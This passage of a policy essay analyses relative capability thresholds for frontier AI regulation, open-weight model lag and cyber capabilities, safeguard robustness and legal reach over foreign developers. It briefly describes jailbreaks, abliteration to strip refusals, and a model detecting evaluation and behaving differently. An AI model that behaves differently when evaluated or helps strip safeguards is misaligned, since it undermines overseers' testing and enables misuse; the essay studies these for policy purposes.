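The rule also allowed a margin for closed models built by training an open-weight model further. According to ArentFox Schiff, these were controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, a developer could add up to 10^26 operations without needing a licence.

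Companies could decide for themselves whether they qualified for the exemption, using the bureau's guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought its clients might find it very difficult to compare a closed model with a published one, and said they could ask the bureau to classify the model instead.

The export rule is an imperfect precedent for safety law, partly because it compared models by compute rather than tested capability. If a Chinese developer had matched the best American model using only 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26, even though the public could download an equally capable model. The rule also had a different purpose. Export controls are meant to keep weights from an adversary, which is pointless if the adversary can download something equally good. A safety test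 can still reveal a fault that the developer ought to repair, whatever other models are available.

We cannot tell from experience how well the floating threshold would have worked, because the bureau announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, three days before most of the compliance requirements were to take effect (*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

### How long a model stays regulated

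Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year on a capability index and the best downloadable model trails by four months. The public baseline is then 15 × 4/12, or 5 points, below the frontier. If the threshold is set exactly at that baseline, the rule covers only models in the five-point band above it. The real lag depends on the task and on who measures it.

A closed model that enters at the top of the band leaves it after four months, when an open-weight model catches up. More generally, if the frontier gains g points a year and the open-weight lag is L months, a new frontier model stays regulated for L − 12m/g months. Small changes to the rule make a large difference:

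| Version of the rule | Width of the regulated band | Time a new frontier model stays regulated |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 5 points | 4 months |
| Margin of 2 points | 3 points | 2.4 months |
| Margin of 5 points | None | Never regulated |
| Line 5 points below the public baseline | 10 points | 8 months |
| Baseline counts only models downloadable for at least 12 months | 20 points | 16 months |

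In the first version, every new frontier model must still be tested before release, and its developer must report incidents during the four months. But a duty that falls due after six months never applies to that model. If a law used the public baseline and applied the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly verifier assessments to individual models, a developer could wait until month six for the first assessment, two months after the model became exempt.

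The developer remains covered only by releasing newer models. If it releases one at the frontier every three months, its duties never stop, because each model is still covered when the next comes out. If it releases one every eight months, it has duties only half the time, though its security and its handling of internal models presumably matter just as much the rest of the time. A law that used the relative rule would do better to apply duties in these two areas to the company for a fixed period, such as two years after it last exceeded the baseline.

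The length of coverage also depends on foreign developers. If they reduce the lag from four months to two, the band shrinks to 2.5 points and each model's coverage to two months, even if the regulator changes nothing. The simplest remedy is a waiting period before a model counts towards the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's definition includes a twelve-month waiting period, but it counts closed models as well as downloadable ones, so on the figures here a new frontier model would meet it for about a year.

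### When the baseline itself is dangerous

Suppose experts agree that any model scoring 100 can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, and a foreign developer publishes one that scores 120. The relative rule would then exempt domestic developers of models scoring between 90 and 120 from their duties just when the public has most reason to worry.

Defenders correctly reply that no domestic precaution can recall a model released abroad, but two models with equal scores are not equally useful to a criminal. Running the largest open-weight models takes hardware and skill, as Tse and colleagues noted, whereas using a closed model without filters would take only an account and a credit card. If American companies removed their safeguards as soon as an equal model could be downloaded, more people would be able to misuse that capability, so the marginal risk is small only if the public model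 is as easy to use as the closed one.

A capability that is dangerous today may be harmless by the time it reaches the public. *Thoughts on open source AI*, which its author endorses only about 50%, describes a scenario in which open-weight models stay two years behind the best closed ones. Defenders could use the closed models during those two years to detect phishing or screen orders for dangerous DNA. The essay therefore criticises people who pick a capability level that would be catastrophic today and conclude that nobody should ever publish a model at that level.

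But under the essay's proposal, a developer could publish weights only after evaluators had identified any significant new harms and society had become robust to them. Under the relative rule, the baseline rises when a foreign company publishes a model, whether or not anyone has prepared for it. At a lag of four months, defenders have a sixth of the time described in the essay.

The baseline can also shift after an agency certifies it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a research group concerned with the loss of human control over AI, told the NTIA that no method can reliably rule out a capability even after training. People later find better prompts, add software tools or fine-tune the model, and it does things that the original tests missed. An open-weight model certified at 90 might perform at 105 a year later. The essay also describes a published model that is harmless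 alongside today's best closed model but dangerous when someone combines it with the next one. The regulator would have to keep retesting old models, including domestic ones whose developers' duties had already lapsed.

Small steps can add up to a large increase in danger without any model triggering the rule. If the margin is 3 points and each new closed model beats the public baseline by 2 before an open-weight model catches up, the baseline rises from 90 to 120 in fifteen steps and no model is ever regulated. Dropping the margin would bring each model under the rule for a while, but if the developer had to assess only marginal risk, it could truthfully report each time that its model added little. Defenders of the rule can say that gradual progress gives society time to adapt, but this is reassuring only if someone is tracking the total increase. A regulator could do so by also comparing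 each new model with the public baseline on a fixed date, such as the day the law took effect.

The rule also gives developers an incentive to publish weights. A company with a closed model that scores 120 could publish a second model with the same score, raising the baseline from 90 to 120 and exempting the first model. With a margin of 5 points, a second model scoring 115 would be enough. Few companies would give away their best product just to avoid an audit, but one that earns its money from cloud computing or advertising would lose less by doing so. If the company released the second model domestically, it would first have to carry out any pre-release tests the law requires, because the model would exceed the baseline until it was published. A foreign affiliate or partner might be able to release it without those tests. Legislators could prevent the simplest version of this strategy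 by excluding a company's own models, and those of its affiliates, from the baseline that applies to it.

Even without any scheming, developers would have a milder incentive to come second, because the first to reach 120 pays for the audits and one that arrives after the open-weight release pays nothing.

Developers can manipulate the scores on both sides of the formula. Under a fixed test, a developer already has a reason to hold its own score down, perhaps by submitting an unfinished model. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the White House told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes this harder. A score can also be low without any deceit by the company because, as MIRI warned, a model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. The relative rule adds an incentive to inflate B(t), which anyone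 can do by training an open-weight model on the test questions. This can exempt closed models that are really far ahead. The regulator can reduce this risk by running the tests itself and keeping the questions secret.

### Adding an absolute danger line

Most of these problems become smaller if a model also carries duties whenever its capability reaches a fixed danger line, D, whatever the public already has. The rule is then

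C > B(t) + m, or C ≥ D

A's model at 120 still exceeds D at 100, so it remains regulated after the foreign release. Arnold and Bernardo suggest similar wording that would let a regulator extend a law in future only to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm.

The "or" is essential because if a model had to both exceed the public baseline and reach the danger line, a foreign release would still exempt it. The 2025 export rule required both conditions, with 10^26 operations in place of D. The White House programme, as Axios describes it, similarly requires a covered model to be closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. Requiring every condition keeps the list of covered models short, but it also lets a foreign developer shorten the list further.

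Axios also reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. That may change, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

While all public models are below D, the relative part of the hybrid covers new models whose dangers nobody yet knows how to test for. Once the public baseline passes D, any model above the baseline is also above D, so the relative part adds nothing, leaving the hybrid as a fixed threshold. A start-up with a closed model that scores 105 then has regulatory duties even though anyone can download a model that scores 120. People who care about marginal risk will object, with some reason.

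Tiered duties, which Arnold and Bernardo also recommend, would answer much of the objection. Every developer above D could report serious incidents and keep basic safeguards, while only those beyond the public baseline would pay for outside audits and extensive testing. Deciding who carries these expensive duties looks like the most sensible use of the public baseline. Someone must still decide where D is, and regulators originally turned to compute because that is hard to do.

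### Relative tests in Europe and in company policies

The EU AI Act also contains a relative test. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities", the basis for finding systemic risk, as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

The European definition compares a model with the leading models, whether or not the public can download them, which reverses the effect of a foreign release. In the two-country case, both models that score 120 meet the European definition because they match the most advanced models, but neither carries duties under the public-baseline rule. A model stops meeting the European definition only when the leading models have surpassed it, and the Act does not specify by how much.

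Other relative tests also cover models close behind the leader. A summary of the White House order of June 2026 quotes American intelligence guidance that defines frontier models as those "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold at one-tenth of the compute of the largest model yet trained. A foreign open-weight release can lower a developer's obligations under such a test only if the foreign model is far ahead of everyone else's.

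*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead compares how fast models improve. A developer would cross its proposed threshold for AI that automates AI research if a new model improved on its predecessor at five times a reference pace. The paper tests this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a score of 161 on its own version of the capabilities index. A model that Anthropic had released 61 days earlier scored 152. That is a gain of about 54 points a year, or 3.3 times a reference pace that works out at about 16 points a year. Because 61 days is a short interval, the paper also compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025, and gets 2.7 times the reference pace. Mythos was below the threshold in both comparisons. Since both were with Anthropic's own earlier models, no foreign release could have changed the result.

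The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lets a developer do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the Code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A new foreign model that nobody has assessed would not normally qualify, however capable it is. This approach follows the sensible part of the marginal-risk argument, that a regulator need not study the same danger twice, without treating a model as acceptable because it is public.

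Some companies' safety policies come closer to the public-baseline rule. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case.

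These clauses are narrower than the public-baseline rule because they depend on a rival's lack of safeguards as well as its capability, and because the company has to decide whether to invoke them and defend its decision. But an open-weight release could trigger them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer whose published framework contains such a clause could relax its safeguards after a foreign release and still be following the framework. The relative rule could therefore operate even though the law's own threshold is fixed.

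## How far open-weight models trail in capability and safeguards

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. How long a relative threshold at the public baseline covers a new closed model depends on this lag. Estimates for 2026 range from a little over three months to about eight. They differ partly because open-weight models are closer to closed models on some tasks than on others, and partly because researchers measure the lag differently.

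### Two ways to count the months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score at release, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a developer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), applies this method to an index of hard benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis maintains. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so an open-weight model can trail by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model.

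Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag differently. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and counts the time since a closed model first clearly beat it. Suppose one closed model scores 100 on 1 January, another scores 110 on 1 March, and an open-weight model scores 100 on 1 May. The simple method, which counts from 1 January, gives a lag of four months. Epoch's method gives a lag of two months on 1 May, because closed models only passed 100 in March. If no better open-weight model has appeared by 1 June, the lag is then three months.

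Epoch also allows for measurement error. It recalculates its capabilities index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this standard, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. The average is six months if the open-weight model's index score itself must be higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two may be equally capable. A legislator who wrote the public baseline into law would have to choose between these standards, and requiring a higher score would keep each new frontier model regulated for about two months longer.

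Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not release some of their best models, and the index cannot include models without public scores.

None of these figures includes the cost of running a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with eight specialised Nvidia chips, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). This is a bigger obstacle for a hobbyist than for a criminal group that can rent such a server. For someone with only a good home computer, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

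Open-weight models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, which partly makes up for the lower chance of success on each attempt.

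### The estimates for 2026

AISI's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main tester of Chinese models. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also in July. Its earlier result for DeepSeek V4 Pro appears in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

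| Source | What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability, averaged over every day since January | The best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's May evaluation | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
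| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation in the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from the length of the task. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, the easiest within reach of a data analyst and the hardest meant for someone with ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take an expert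 roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the wider gap as a sign that open-weight models can be superficially strong but generalise less well. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

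Public tests can also overstate a model's ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap is wider on the second test partly because the strongest models all score near the top of the science test. But Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the software-rewriting test.

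The capability gap between models also depends on the software around them. *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, a survey of Chinese chip plans in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is now among the most heavily used models in the world. According to a companion OhmyNews article, it scored 36.8 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With web search and the ability to run code, both scored about 64. A regulator who measured the baseline without tools would therefore find a wide gap that many users never encounter.

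CAISI's figures do not look slanted, although it may have a bias of its own because it belongs to the department that promotes American technology. When it found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged, the Secretary of Commerce announced that "American AI dominates", as NIST reported. But CAISI's result on the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 nearly matches AISI's, and its estimate of general capability is close to Epoch's stricter one.

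The Chinese developer Tencent counts its new model, Hy4, among the strongest open-weight models but concedes that it is still far behind the leading closed ones, according to CafeF. Tencent says gaps remain in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks.

AISI cautioned with its estimate that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out in February 2026 or earlier, before the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. It could not predict whether open-weight models would match those advances as quickly.

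### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes a model with 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million that would have made it a large frontier developer in California.

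Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a service on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Government testers found a much larger gap in cyber capability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Active defenders and security alerts would have made this harder in a real network. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in the engine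 that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Its most severe result is running code of the model's choice on the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The leading American models, which the institutes tested without their external safeguards, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.AI considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards.

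Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, and anyone could download it from 4 November. Moonshot's own figures are impressive, but CafeF had found no independent test of the model by 8 November. Independent tests of slightly older models are a reason to be cautious about those figures. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test made up of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%.

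### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system) without human help. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that similarly capable models had reached the public.

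The closest match is on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference this small could be chance. On this test, the lag was four to five months, even though few outsiders could use Mythos Preview.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has reason to stress the danger of open weights, but other testers also found a large advance. Japan's AI safety institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. Epoch AI used the model to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity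 Gains*, an article on the launch, had suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure on the hardest part of ExploitBench. That argument is hard to apply to GLM-5.3 given these results.

GLM-5.3 does much worse when it has to carry out a whole operation. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported that, in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied partly on code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs examined, so its scores may overstate its ability to find new flaws.

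Epoch AI's October estimate supports the same conclusion. Epoch explains that its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. GLM-5.3, released in August, scores at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

GLM-5.3 has therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning a known browser flaw into an exploit, but the evidence does not show that it has matched Mythos Preview's overall cyber capability. This is still serious for defenders, because a skilled attacker can plan the operation and use the model to write the exploit.

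### What keeps the lag short

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all the work behind it. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI did not respond, and nobody appears to have proved the claim. GLM-5.2 appeared less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 went on the market, which would have left time to train on GPT-5.5's answers in the last stages of training but hardly enough to build a new model around them.

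The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may be why Kimi K3 does so much worse at exploits than on general tests. This is plausible because closed models sold to the public often block exploit work, and a distilled model is likely to be weakest where the original model doesn't provide answers. Distillation does not explain GLM-5.3's skill at exploits, though, so Chinese developers can evidently acquire that skill in other ways.

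Published methods also help competitors. Moonshot released a technical report and key training infrastructure along with Kimi K3's weights, so others can build on its work without guessing how it was done.

Later developers also need much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index, about the same as Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released less than seven months earlier after using roughly 86 times as much compute. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute, but GPT-5, which scored 150, also took about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its compute estimates for both closed models speculative. Even if they are several times too high, a developer could get close to the frontier of mid-2025 while staying below both the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and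 the higher American one.

### What could lengthen it

American controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China limit how many large training runs and experiments Chinese developers can carry out. In November, DeepSeek capped the use of its free service because it was short of chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews. But demand for one of its models had quadrupled in two months, so the shortage is weak evidence that the controls slow training. Alibaba's chief executive announced the same month that the company was already training its next models on its own chips, though it has not disclosed their performance or the scale of the work. The controls would probably matter more for a developer trying to lead than for one that follows by distillation, which takes less compute.

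Closed developers can make distillation harder by limiting how much each account may request, banning suspicious customers and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. But a company can spread its requests over many accounts, and any answer useful to a customer is also useful as training data. Keeping a model off the market is more effective because outsiders then have no answers to copy. It also means the frontier is further ahead than public scores show.

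Open-weight developers may also keep more of their best work closed. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later, it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only by subscription and announced no plan to release the weights, according to OhmyNews. If other companies did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind even if the best Chinese models kept pace with American ones.

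### Safeguards trail further than capability

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability. It refused none of the tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

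SaferAI accessed GLM-5.2 through an API, according to a newsletter from the design company ZURB. If Z.AI ran the API, it could have filtered the requests but evidently did not, so the result reflects Z.AI's choices as much as any limit of open weights. Z.AI had also not published a safety framework for the model.

CAISI downloaded the weights, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and got a more mixed result. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it never refused on ten exploit-development tasks. It seems to refuse requests that state a criminal purpose, but not requests that present the same work as a technical exercise. This is hard for every developer to fix, because security professionals make similar requests for good reasons. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American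 models and fewer than other Chinese ones.

Safeguards on later open-weight models have not worked much better. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked broadly on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But unlike Z.AI, xAI and Google can patch every copy in use.

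### Why the weights' holder can remove refusals

A model learns to refuse late in training, after it has learned the subject matter, so removing the refusals leaves the knowledge intact. People do this by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and changes the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's researchers used abliteration on GLM-5.3, and the altered model refused less while still performing most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari.

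Filters are even easier to avoid, because they are not part of the weights. Mistral has published one, Shieldstral, that anyone can run next to an open-weight model. It is useful to a hospital or school that wants protection, but someone planning an attack will not install it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. An attacker who strips out the model's refusals then gains much less, because the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. Tencent says it did this for Hy4 by excluding content that teaches cyberattacks. CafeF reported that Tencent's own security laboratories then found no prominent risk in the model's attack capability. Hy4 also scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biological experiments, well below the leading models. Tencent had promised the weights but not yet released them, so outsiders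 could not yet check whether determined retraining could fill the gaps in the model's knowledge.

Even when a developer filters training data well, users can supply the missing information in a prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or fine-tune it on the excluded documents. Filtering should work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find, as some of it is in biology. It is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of software as fixing a bug. Much of the code that GLM-5.3 recalled in Irregular's tests was presumably ordinary open-source software, and removing all of it from the training data would make the model poor at programming and harder to sell.

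Developers can also try to train a model to resist tampering, so that later changes to the weights either fail to restore a dangerous skill or damage the model's other abilities. An attacker has unlimited attempts and can choose a method the developer did not anticipate, so a defence that survives one kind of retraining may fail against another. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

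How easily a model's restrictions can be removed depends on how the company imposed them. Moonshot restricted its upgraded Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If Moonshot did so only by training the model to refuse, anyone who downloads it can probably undo the restriction. If Moonshot left the skill out, an attacker would first have to teach it to the model, which takes considerable money and expertise for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

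## From a foreign release to domestic use: whom the law can reach

A downloaded model usually passes through several companies on its way to a user. Moonshot trains Kimi in Beijing, and the American site Hugging Face distributes the weights. Another company may then retrain them. A cloud provider rents out machines to run the model, and a business builds a product on it. American and European authorities have little power over Moonshot but a good deal over most of the others.

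### The foreign developer

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. A free release counts if it is part of the company's business, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Moonshot can therefore have duties under the Act once it publishes weights for Europeans to download, even if it has no office or customers in Europe.

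Under Article 54, a developer outside the Union must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission thus has a contact in Europe, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer.

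Many open-weight developers need no representative, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
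|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify, but some newer Chinese licences may not. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model loses the exemption if its licence sets limits based on the number of users. Its developer would then need a representative even if the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

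Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.AI, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it can collect a fine only from assets in a member state or with another country's help, which Chinese courts don't have to give. A developer with no assets in Europe risks only its future business there. Alibaba is much more exposed because it sells goods and cloud services to Europeans, and 3% of its turnover would be several billion dollars.

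Some developers try to stay outside the Act by excluding Europe from their licences. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models, for example, do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Europeans can still download the files. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe counts as the model's provider, the Act's term for the responsible company. This moves the duties to a company the Commission can fine, but which may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

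The United States has no federal safety law for frontier models, so its power over foreign developers comes mainly from controlling chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the export rule of January 2025 extended American jurisdiction to weights that foreign companies had trained on controlled American equipment. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

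The department did so in a new rule about rented computing power. A seller will need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 750 of them need about seven months to reach the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented foreign machines without triggering the rule, but training would be slow and leave no chips for experiments. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in response.

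The Commerce Department can also put a developer on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes a listing as effectively barring Americans from a company's technology without a licence. This seems to overstate the effect on published weights. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already listed, yet Hugging Face openly ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse July's break-in. A business takes a bigger legal risk if it sends technical information back to a listed developer than if it only runs the weights. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns companies with export-control exposure to consider how they interact with a Chinese model, not just whether they use one.

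### Hosting sites and mirror copies

Hugging Face does business in both America and Europe, so authorities in either place can act against it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to provide a way to report illegal content, and a host that knows of such content and leaves it up can become liable. The Act's broad definition of illegal content would arguably cover a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. American hosts have no similar general duty for dangerous models. The established US takedown procedure is for copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

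Takedowns quickly lose effect as people copy the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where they kept circulating despite Meta's removal requests. Many Chinese models are also officially hosted on ModelScope, a site that Alibaba runs and that Western authorities cannot easily compel to remove them. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.56 terabytes, takes only about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

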